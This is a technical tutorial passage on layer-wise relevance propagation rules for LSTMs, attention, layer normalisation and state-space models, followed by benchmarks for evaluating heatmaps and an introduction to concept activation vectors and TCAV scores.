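A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory. At each step it computes

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new signal

An LSTM updates its cell state by adding two products, each of a gate and a signal. The gates are activations between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current input and its previous output. Relevance propagation needs no new rule for the addition, but it does need one for the products. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) give all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

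For example, let the old memory be 2, the new signal 0.5 and both gates 0.5. The two products are 1 and 0.25, so the new memory is 1.25. If its relevance is also 1.25, the old memory receives 1 and the new signal receives 0.25. The rule treats the gates as fixed weights and preserves the total relevance.

The argument for the rule is that a gate only controls how much of a signal passes through, while the signal supplies the content. The drawback is that an input receives no relevance for opening or closing a gate. If the word "not" causes the network to close the forget gate on an earlier "good", the relevance of "not" won't reflect this. The same rule makes LRP possible for the knowledge-tracing model that Lu and colleagues explained.

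### Attention in transformers

Most current language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. Its attention layers let tokens exchange information. They compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. To update one token, the network multiplies its query by every token's key to get a score for each. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, and the network uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

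An example with single numbers instead of vectors shows why this is difficult. Let the query be 1.1, the keys 1 and 0, and the values 4 and 1. The scores are 1.1 and 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25. Suppose its relevance is also 3.25.

Gradient times input assigns 3.25 to the values, 0.62 to the query and 0.62 to the keys, a total of 4.49. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that this kind of error arises whenever scores and values are correlated. They are likely to be correlated because the network computes both from the same tokens.

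Their solution is to treat the attention weights as constants. The output is then a weighted sum of the values, which receive relevance of 3 and 0.25. As with the LSTM, the part that controls the weighting receives no relevance, so the query and the keys get none. Programmers can implement the rule by using "detach" to stop the gradient at the attention weights, then computing gradient times input.

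Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance through the attention weights. This requires two more rules.

One rule is for products of two activations, which occur when attention weights multiply values and when queries multiply keys. Applying the epsilon rule to both factors would count the relevance twice, so AttnLRP gives half to each. Achtibat and colleagues derive this split from Shapley values with zero as the reference. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so the two get equal shares. In the example, the values receive 1.5 and 0.125, and so do the attention weights.

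The other rule is for softmax. If xᵢ is a score, sᵢ the resulting attention weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · ΣR)

where ΣR is the total relevance of all the attention weights. The rule comes from a Taylor expansion at the actual scores. In the example ΣR is 1.625, so the first score receives 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.625) = 0.31. The second receives nothing because it is zero. The first score is a product of the query and a key, so each of them gets 0.15.

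| Recipient | Gradient times input | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Query | 0.62 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Keys | 0.62 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Total | 4.49 | 3.25 | 1.93 |

The 1.32 of relevance missing in AttnLRP goes to a constant term in the Taylor expansion, which acts like a bias. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that softmax returns equal weights, not zero, when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. They count this relevance as preserved, but here about 40% of the total never reaches the input.

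Earlier methods enforced conservation at this step and became unstable. One passes each attention weight's relevance straight to its score. In the example, the second score is zero but would receive a relevance of 0.125, and the next rule would then divide by zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on LLaMa 2, a language model from Meta, the relevances reached about 10¹⁵ in size and the heatmap looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and with the rules from *XAI for Transformers*, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

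One limitation of the softmax rule is that adding the same number to both scores changes how it divides relevance between them, even though this has no effect on the network's answer. For example, adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the scores' relevances become 0.59 and −0.28 instead of 0.31 and 0, with the same sum.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers repeatedly apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation at inference, it calculates both from the current input, so software can't merge it into another layer.

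Dividing by the standard deviation also makes gradient times input fail almost completely. If every activation doubles, so does the standard deviation, and the output stays almost the same. The relevances below the layer add up to the effect of scaling all the activations together, so their total is almost zero. The small remainder comes from a constant added to the formula to avoid division by zero. With a variance of 1 and a constant of 10⁻⁶, a common setting, about a millionth of the relevance remains.

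Ali and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant too. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the usual rule for linear layers applies to it. AttnLRP keeps this solution, and Achtibat and colleagues derive it from deep Taylor decomposition with zero as the reference point. As with the basic rule, the derivation is only as convincing as that choice of reference point.

### How much the transformer rules improve explanations

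Ali and colleagues compared their rules with gradient times input by starting from an empty text, restoring the tokens from most to least relevant, and recording how quickly the model's probability for the correct class rose. They did the same with graphs of molecules and handwritten digits. Their full method had the best score on all nine datasets. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, it scored 0.908 out of 1, against 0.847 for gradient times input. On tweets labelled by emotion, it scored 0.750, against 0.652.

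Most of the gain came from the layer normalisation rule. On SST-2, the attention rule alone raised the score only to 0.855, while the normalisation rule alone raised it to 0.907. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, the attention rule alone was slightly worse than gradient times input.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that their method also had no relevance rule for the activation functions between attention layers. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, for which gradient times input doesn't conserve relevance. At an input of 1, it produces about 29% too much relevance. AttnLRP uses the identity rule, which passes relevance through such a function unchanged, since the function has only one input and the relevance doesn't need to be divided.

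Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with these earlier rules on larger models. For LLaMa 2 and the image transformer ViT-B-16, they removed parts of the input from most to least relevant, and also in the opposite order, and scored each method by the area between the two logit curves. For the language models Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, they used the share of questions for which the most relevant token lay within the correct answer in the text.

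| Model and task | Gradient times input | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, next word in Wikipedia | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B-16, images | 0.80 | 2.53 | 6.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Most of the large gain for images comes from the gamma rule rather than from the handling of attention. When Achtibat and colleagues added the gamma rule to the earlier method, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, so AttnLRP's own rules account for only the remaining 0.13. For image models, they suggest skipping softmax if speed matters.

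The question-answering results are also less clear than they look, because they measure whether an explanation highlights the place where a person would find the answer, and the model may have used other parts of the text too. On a related measure, the overlap between the tokens marked relevant and the answer, AttnLRP scored 0.72 on Mixtral, while AtMan, which suppresses tokens one at a time, scored 0.83.

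### Gated layers and mixture-of-experts models

The results for Mixtral show how much a single missing rule can matter. In the layers between their attention layers, LLaMa 2 and Mixtral both multiply two sets of activations, one of which acts as a gate. Mixtral is also a mixture-of-experts model, with eight alternative sub-networks, called experts, in each of these layers. For every token, a router scores the experts, selects the highest-scoring few and combines their outputs using softmax weights.

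*XAI for Transformers* doesn't cover gates and routers of this kind, so Achtibat and colleagues extended its approach by treating both as constants. They then switched to AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time. On the questions for Mixtral, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the attention rules, then to 0.78 with the rule for gated layers and to 0.96 with the routing rule. Flan-T5-XL, which has neither gates nor routers, gained very little from AttnLRP.

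This is good evidence that treating a router as a constant discards useful information, although it comes from one model and one task. The routing rule divides relevance among the selected experts, but it can't explain why the router didn't select the others, because their outputs never entered the calculation.

### Positional encodings

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some add a position vector to the token's vector before the first layer. Others, including the LLaMA models, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, a technique called rotary encoding.

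In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods left out the relevance that belongs to the position. Their method, PA-LRP, builds on AttnLRP. Where a network adds position vectors, PA-LRP divides each entry's relevance between the token and the position in proportion to their values. If a token contributes 3 and its position contributes 1, the position receives a quarter of the relevance. For rotary encoding, PA-LRP assigns relevance to the rotation in every layer and adds it to the token's total at the end.

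Bakish and colleagues' method raised a score like the one Ali and colleagues used from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions for LLaMa 3. For next-word prediction, the score rose only from 0.559 to 0.562. Bakish and colleagues also report that their method reduced one error measure by 51% on a small LLaMa model, but that figure is for a variant that uses only positional relevance. Their table gives 39% for the full method. For image models, their method was better at identifying unimportant regions, but in half the tests it was slightly worse at identifying the most important ones.

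Whether position should receive relevance depends on what the user wants to know. A position vector is similar to a bias, because the network adds the same one whatever the word is. Someone who asks which words mattered could reasonably leave position out, but someone who suspects that a model favours the first answer in a list needs it. PA-LRP keeps only positive relevance in the final step, so its totals no longer equal the score. This loss of conservation was one of the objections to earlier methods.

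### State-space models

State-space models are an alternative to attention. The best known, Mamba, reads a sequence one token at a time and updates an internal state:

new state = A × old state + B × input

Mamba then multiplies the state by a third factor, C, to produce an output. These equations would be linear if A, B and C were fixed, but Mamba calculates B and C from each input, along with a step size that changes A. The three factors therefore work much like the gates of an LSTM.

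*MambaLRP*, by Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), handles them in the same way, by treating A, B and C as constants when it propagates relevance. Mamba also multiplies the output by the activations of a separate branch, and there MambaLRP divides relevance equally between the two, as AttnLRP does for products. A new architecture therefore doesn't always need new mathematics, but someone still has to decide, for each product, whether to treat one factor as constant or divide relevance equally.

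### Tracing relevance to internal components

Researchers use the relevance of units inside a network to look for circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a particular task. They don't always need rules for the whole network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank a translation model's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. Its backward pass stopped at the layer under study, so the layers below needed no rules.

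Achtibat and colleagues traced how Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed the sentence "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant units, in layer 17, also responded strongly to sentences about cold weather. When they switched this unit off and amplified another that responded to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. The two units together therefore influence the answer, but changing both at once doesn't separate their effects or identify a complete circuit.

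### What the software supports and checks

Most LRP programs attach a rule to each module, a ready-made building block such as a convolutional or attention layer. Zennit, a library for the PyTorch framework, replaces the gradient with relevance at the modules the user selects. Its canonizers rewrite parts of a network, for example by merging batch normalisation. Lee and Millan Arias describe Zennit as the most flexible implementation available, but note that adapting it to unfamiliar designs requires work of its own. They cite Zennit's developers as saying that LRP is difficult to customise in two other libraries, Captum and iNNvestigate.

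In December 2025, Lee and Millan Arias listed the model families supported by LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP. These were Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, and they noted that each needs its own modified copy of the model's code. According to its documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, LXT also offers a slower version that follows the mathematics explicitly. The faster approach changes the backward pass in a few places and multiplies the resulting gradient by the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this approach for a transformer that forecasts time series.

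Software packages differ in how they handle a layer that has no rule. Captum stops with an error message requesting one. In Zennit, the layer keeps its ordinary gradient, which is harmless for some operations but badly wrong for layer normalisation. ExplainabilityMethods, a Julia package, checks by default whether a model is compatible and whether it ends in a softmax, which the user should remove so that LRP starts from the logit. A compatibility check can confirm only that each layer has a rule, not that the rule suits the model.

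A user with an unsupported layer can often rewrite it as operations that already have rules. If the layer applies a function to each activation separately, the identity rule is enough. If it is linear except for coefficients that depend on the input, the user can treat those coefficients as constants, as Ali and colleagues did. If it multiplies two factors, the user has to decide whether one of them is a gate. For anything else, the user has to derive a rule, for example from a Taylor expansion.

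The user can then check the new layer by comparing the total relevance above and below it on real inputs. A large difference that biases and stabilisers don't explain suggests a mistake, though matching totals don't rule one out.

Storing activations can take too much memory even when every layer has a rule. Achtibat and colleagues couldn't explain the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 at its full input length of 4,096 tokens on a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, although their program recomputed some activations to save memory.

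### A particular architecture or a set of rules

Lee and Millan Arias try to remove the dependence on architecture by writing rules for elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for modules. Designers keep inventing modules, but build most of them from the same few dozen operations. PyTorch already records these operations as a graph to compute gradients, and Lee and Millan Arias's program, DynamicLRP, follows this graph backwards.

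PyTorch's computation graph doesn't always contain the values LRP needs. For example, LRP needs the terms of a sum to divide the relevance among them, but PyTorch doesn't store them because the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on their values. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the division, continues backwards until it finds stored activations, and recalculates the missing terms from them.

DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including language, image and speech models and Mamba. Of the 25 operations it missed, 24 were in Mamba and involved splitting an array into pieces, and a rule for this should be easy to add. Lee and Millan Arias tested the quality of the explanations on only four models, which did not include Mamba. DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP on an image transformer, and it scored 1.77 against Zennit's 1.69 on VGG16,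 a convolutional network.

Supporting an operation is easier than choosing the right rule for it. A multiplication in an LSTM's gate looks the same in the graph as one in attention, but the usual rules for the two differ. Lee and Millan Arias still adjusted their settings to the model. For the image transformer, they skipped softmax and used a γ of 130 in the convolutional layer, where Achtibat and colleagues had used 0.25. They switched on AttnLRP's rules for only one of their two language models.

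LRP can therefore be applied to any architecture, provided that every operation has a suitable rule and the model's weights and activations are accessible. Swamy and colleagues wrote in 2023 that in-hoc methods "require specific model architectures", which was a fair description of LRP in practice because many transformer layers still lacked good rules. Researchers have since written most of these rules, but usually after the architecture was already in wide use. *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI* (Samek, 2024), a set of lecture slides by one of LRP's developers, still describes adapting LRP to completely new architectures as challenging. Existing software can explain standard convolutional networks and common language models, but a new design may require original research first.

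## Tests of relevance scores

LRP can run without errors on every layer of a network and still produce a misleading heatmap. There is usually no right answer to compare the heatmap with, because how the network reached its decision is what the heatmap is meant to show. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% of them reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. The same share compared explanations with expert knowledge, while 23.5% either didn't test faithfulness or assumed it.

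A heatmap that looks right to an expert may still explain little. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap that highlights the whole digit looks sensible but doesn't explain why the network chose 3 over 8. A better one also highlights the blank space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes.

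### Deleting the most relevant inputs

If a heatmap correctly identifies the pixels behind a prediction, destroying those pixels should quickly lower the score. Samek and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They divide an image into small regions, rank the regions by relevance and replace them one after another with random pixel values, starting with the most relevant. After each step they run the network again. The measure is the average drop in the score:

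AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here f is the network's score for the class, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L, the last step. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Researchers average it over many images, and a larger value means the score fell sooner.

The test depends only on the order of the relevances, not their sizes or signs, as the two-input network from the explanation of LRP's rules shows. Its output is 2 for the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and the basic rule gives them relevances of −1 and 3. Deleting x₂ first, by setting it to zero, changes the output to −1, and deleting x₁ as well changes it to 0. The drops from the original output are 0 before any deletion, 3 after the first and 2 after the second, so the AOPC is 1.67. In the opposite order it is only 0.67. The epsilon, gamma and z⁺-rules also rank x₂ above x₁, so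 they all score 1.67 too, even though the rules differ on whether x₁ counted for or against the output.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397, and replaced 100 regions per image, or 15.7% of its area. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution, an older method that runs a network's filters backwards and discards negative signals, came second. Heatmaps of the gradient's size came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than replacing regions in random order.

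This comparison leaves out gradient times input, which equals LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks, so it can't show whether LRP's other rules improve on that product. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) included it in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They tested three image classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, by replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches. Several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one. Developers of LRP took part in both studies, so independent replication would be valuable.

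### The choice of replacement

An image with a hundred patches of random noise is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the patches hid important evidence or because the network behaves erratically on such images, and the test doesn't show which. Blurring the patches instead keeps their average colours and is less disruptive, but a blurred patch is still unusual and may still contain information.

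The choice of replacement can even reverse a ranking. In the two-input network, suppose deleting an input sets it to 3 instead of 0. Deleting x₂ then raises the output from 2 to 3.5, while deleting x₁ lowers it to 0. An explanation that ranks x₁ first would score 0.83, and one that ranks x₂ first −0.33. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that rankings of explanation methods in real comparisons are also highly sensitive to the replacement, whether a test deletes inputs or restores them to an empty image. The comparisons of transformer rules by Ali and colleagues and by Achtibat and colleagues relied largely on such tests, so they depend on this choice too.

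One alternative, called Remove and Retrain, deletes the most relevant pixels from every training image and trains a new network on the result, so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar to the network being tested. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* objects that this network is different from the one that produced the heatmaps.

### Randomising the weights

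*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing explanations by changing the network instead of the image. A network's weights contain what it learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change an explanation of its decisions. The test randomises layers either individually or cumulatively, usually starting from the last layer, and compares the heatmaps before and after. A related test compares the original network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

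The comparison often uses structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), its heatmaps performed well on other measures, but the tests showed that they were largely independent of the network's weights and training data.

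In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that several versions of LRP also failed. They explained why rules that pass back only positive relevance fail.

Suppose that every layer has two units, and that the z⁺-rule always divides the first unit's relevance 70 to 30 between the two units below, and the second unit's 40 to 60. After one layer, each unit's share of the relevance differs by 30 percentage points depending on whether all the relevance started at the first unit or the second. After two layers, the shares are 61% and 39% if it started at the first unit, and 52% and 48% if it started at the second, so the difference has shrunk to 9 points. After five layers it is about a quarter of a point. If the starting unit represents the class that the user wants to explain, the choice of class would hardly affect the heatmap.

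Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can therefore change only the overall strength or sign of the heatmap. Negative entries can prevent this. If the first unit passed on 140% and −40% of its relevance, and the second −20% and 120%, the difference between the two cases would grow at every layer. Small differences would grow too, which helps explain why rules that keep negative relevance tend to produce noisy heatmaps.

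The proof concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how quickly the effect appears in real networks. They started the backward pass from two random sets of relevances and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They used 200 images each for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network.

| LRP rule | Does the proof cover it? | Result |
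|---|---|---|
| z⁺ (alpha-beta with α = 1, β = 0) | Yes | Converged fastest, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network |
| w² and the variant for pixel values | Yes | Must converge if repeated over enough layers |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | No | Converged anyway |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | No | Converged considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| Basic rule in dense layers, alpha-beta in convolutional layers | Only in part | Still converged in the convolutional layers |
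| Basic rule throughout | No | Did not converge |

The z⁺-rule produced almost the same VGG-16 heatmap for a Persian cat as for a King Charles spaniel in the same photograph. The combination of rules, which resembles what LRP's developers recommend, did better on VGG-16 because the dense layers could still change the relevance of whole areas of the image, though not the finer detail within them. The combination helped less on ResNet-50 because that network has only one dense layer.

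This analysis did not include the gamma rule. The rule approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows, so large values of γ should cause the same problem, while small values preserve more negative relevance. DeepLIFT, in which positive and negative relevance influence each other, did not converge.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because standard test images usually contain a single object, so a heatmap that highlights whatever stands out looks correct. They add that the problem may be harmless in some uses, such as brain scans where simple local features are enough to predict a disease. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, a 2025 follow-up, reaches similar results under milder assumptions and also covers guided backpropagation, which doesn't fit the original proof.

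### How much a heatmap should change

In their 2022 reply, Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to changes in the weights, but reject ranking methods by the size of that response. The versions of LRP that scored badly on randomisation did well in tests that deleted inputs, and they give two main reasons for the difference.

Noise in the heatmaps improves the randomisation score, which gives the noisy gradient methods an unfair advantage. SSIM depends on the covariance between matching patches of two heatmaps, and this is close to zero for unrelated random patterns. A program that drew a new random heatmap each time, without using the network, would therefore get an almost perfect score.

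Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful heatmap should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations are also likely to remain influential. If one group of units has activations ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and its contribution under random weights is positive, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more.

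Skip connections preserve even more of the original signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones because most of the signal bypassed that layer through the skip connection. The LRP heatmap also barely changed. They separated the relevance by route and showed that the part passing through the randomised layer had changed, while the larger part passing through the skip connection had not.

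Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had already found that the result depends on the task. They built images with more than one object, so that networks trained on different tasks had to use different parts of the same image. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this version of the test.

These are good reasons not to treat a higher randomisation score as proof of a better method, but they don't fully answer Sixt and colleagues. The cosine test leaves the weights alone and changes only the relevance at the start of the backward pass, so skip connections and strong activations can't explain why a heatmap stays the same, or why the cat and the dog received the same one. Anyone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another should therefore avoid using the z⁺-rule throughout and check that the heatmaps for the two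 classes differ.

### Images with a known answer

Deleting inputs and randomising weights both create conditions that did not occur in the network's training. Arras, Osman and Samek avoided this with CLEVR-XAI, a set of 10,000 computer-generated images with questions about them. Each image shows three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" has one relevant object, and the software that generated the image records exactly which pixels belong to it.

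The network is a Relation Network, which combines features of the image with a representation of the question. It answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. For the correct answers, the benchmark measures the share of all relevance that falls on the target object, called mass accuracy. Rank accuracy instead takes as many of the most relevant pixels as the object contains and measures how many of them lie on it. The table also gives the mass accuracy when relevance on any object counts as correct:

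| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best version | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| z⁺-rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

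SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. LRP also did well on harder questions that involve several objects, with a mass accuracy of 0.82 for the objects the question singles out. On simple questions that the network answered with near certainty, LRP's score rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Some of the relevance that misses the target may therefore reflect the network's uncertainty rather than an error by LRP.

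Each method's score is for its best version, chosen on the same benchmark. Users normally have no such benchmark, and the choice of version mattered a great deal. LRP's best version used the z⁺-rule in the hidden layers and a special rule for pixels. LRP did very poorly with the epsilon rule in every layer, although that rule had slightly outperformed the alpha-beta rule in the deletion tests of 2015. The score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when its reference image was black instead of the average colour.

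Mass accuracy also depends on how the relevances of a pixel's three colour channels are combined into one number. The best results came from squaring them, which concentrates relevance on the strongest pixels. If two pixels have relevances of 3 and 1, the stronger one has 75% of the total before squaring and 90% afterwards. Squaring also removes the sign, so the benchmark doesn't test whether LRP correctly separates evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

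The z⁺-rule did surprisingly well in a network with 12 layers, given how quickly it converged in the experiments of Sixt and colleagues. Arras, Osman and Samek suggest that convergence may become a serious problem only in much deeper networks, but this doesn't fit the result for six layers. The two tests may instead measure different things. The question changes the activations inside the network, and the z⁺-rule uses those activations to divide relevance. A heatmap could therefore highlight the right object for each question but barely change with the answer the user chose to explain. CLEVR-XAI can't detect this because it tests explanations only of the answer that the network gave.

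### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

LRP's rank has varied across later comparisons, which have mostly added evidence that a method's rank depends on the measure, the data and the settings.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) tested explanation methods on three datasets of satellite and aerial images. Occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the model's score changes, came first on one measure of faithfulness, with an average of 0.73. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT came first on another, with 0.61. Random heatmaps beat every real method on a measure of stability for two of the datasets. They also scored well on randomisation, as Binder and colleagues had predicted.

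A method's settings can also reverse the ranking. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), SmoothGrad beats Integrated Gradients on all eight measures, which include localisation, the effect of deleting pixels, and stability. In CLEVR-XAI, Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad on both main measures. The two studies are consistent, however, because the 2026 comparison uses a black reference image for Integrated Gradients, and with that setting it also fell behind SmoothGrad in CLEVR-XAI.

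*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) tested four combinations of LRP rules and six other methods, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM. It reports that common tools failed systematically and argues that researchers need to validate methods separately for brain images. The LRP combinations resemble those that converged on ResNet-50 in the earlier experiments, so good results on photographs would be weak evidence for using them on brain scans.

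*Feature salience* (2026) concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than how useful it is for the task. It tested five methods, including LRP with the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, on images with and without watermarks and on darkened and brightened images. It also compared them with an edge detector that does not use the network. This control is useful because a heatmap that mostly traces outlines may look convincing while containing little information about the network.

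*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares explanation methods on convolutional networks and image transformers, but it doesn't include LRP. Captum's version of LRP doesn't run on modern transformers, and the paper leaves suitable rules to future work. Its measures also didn't clearly separate the methods it did include. Many heatmaps scored close to the maximum on a test of whether the most relevant point lies on the object, because the objects were near the centre of the image. Scores were close to zero on a measure that tests faithfulness by covering parts of the image.

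A benchmark rank is therefore a poor basis for choosing LRP for a particular model. A more informative test is to add a known cue, such as a watermark, to some of the training images and confirm that the trained network relies on it. The user can then check whether the chosen LRP rules assign relevance to the cue in that network, and little or none in a second network that does not rely on it.

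## How concept activation vectors and TCAV work

After running LRP, a person still has to decide what the relevant pixels or units represent. With concept activation vectors (CAVs), the user first chooses a concept, such as "striped", and then measures how the network's output responds to it. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) calls such a human-defined attribute a symbolic concept. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data.

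### From examples to a vector

A network usually has no unit labelled "striped", so Kim and colleagues define the concept through examples. The user collects images of striped objects and a set of counterexamples, usually random images, then runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one chosen layer. If the layer has m units, each image's activations form a point in m-dimensional space.

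The user then trains a linear classifier on these points. It learns weights w and a constant b so that w · a + b is positive when the activations a come from a concept example and negative when they come from a counterexample. The boundary between the two sets is the hyperplane where this sum is zero (a line in two dimensions). The vector w is at right angles (normal) to this boundary and points towards the concept examples. Dividing w by its length gives the CAV, v.

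Suppose the layer has two units, with activations a₁ and a₂, and the average activations are (4, 5) for the concept examples and (1, 1) for the counterexamples. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is (0.6, 0.8). A classifier with this vector as its normal and a boundary halfway between the averages would classify an input as an example of the concept when 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ is more than 3.9.

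The difference between the averages can also serve as a CAV, without any classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite a measurement in which this method was about 46 times faster on average. In their own tests on tabular data, it also gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computing time. A classifier can give a different direction, because it is trained to separate the two sets as well as possible.

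### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

Moving a layer's activations along the CAV makes them look more like those of the concept examples. Concept sensitivity is the rate at which a class's logit changes during this movement:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for input x, h is the part of the network that maps those activations to the logit, and ∇h is the logit's gradient with respect to those activations. The dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and sums the products.

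The TCAV score summarises a whole class:

TCAV score = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

For example, take the CAV (0.6, 0.8) and a class with five inputs:

| Input | Gradient | Calculation | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 | 0.4 |
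| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 5 | (0, 0.1) | 0 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.08 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so it would still be 0.6 if the fifth sensitivity were 8 instead of 0.08. If the fifth sensitivity were −0.08, the score would fall to 0.4.

A high score therefore doesn't imply a strong effect. A concept that raises the logit of every zebra image by a negligible amount has a score of 1. A concept that raises it slightly for 60% of the images and lowers it sharply for the rest has a score of 0.6. A score of 0 can mean either that every sensitivity is negative or that every sensitivity is zero, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*.

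Kim and colleagues chose the sign because it is easy to interpret across a whole class, and note that other measures could include the size. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for language models, uses the sensitivities themselves. Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve. A sensitivity far above zero counts as almost 1, one far below zero as almost 0, and one near zero as about a half. The parameter α sets the curve's steepness. With α = 1, the five inputs have a score of 0.56, and changing the last sensitivity from 0.08 to −0.08 lowers it only to 0.55.

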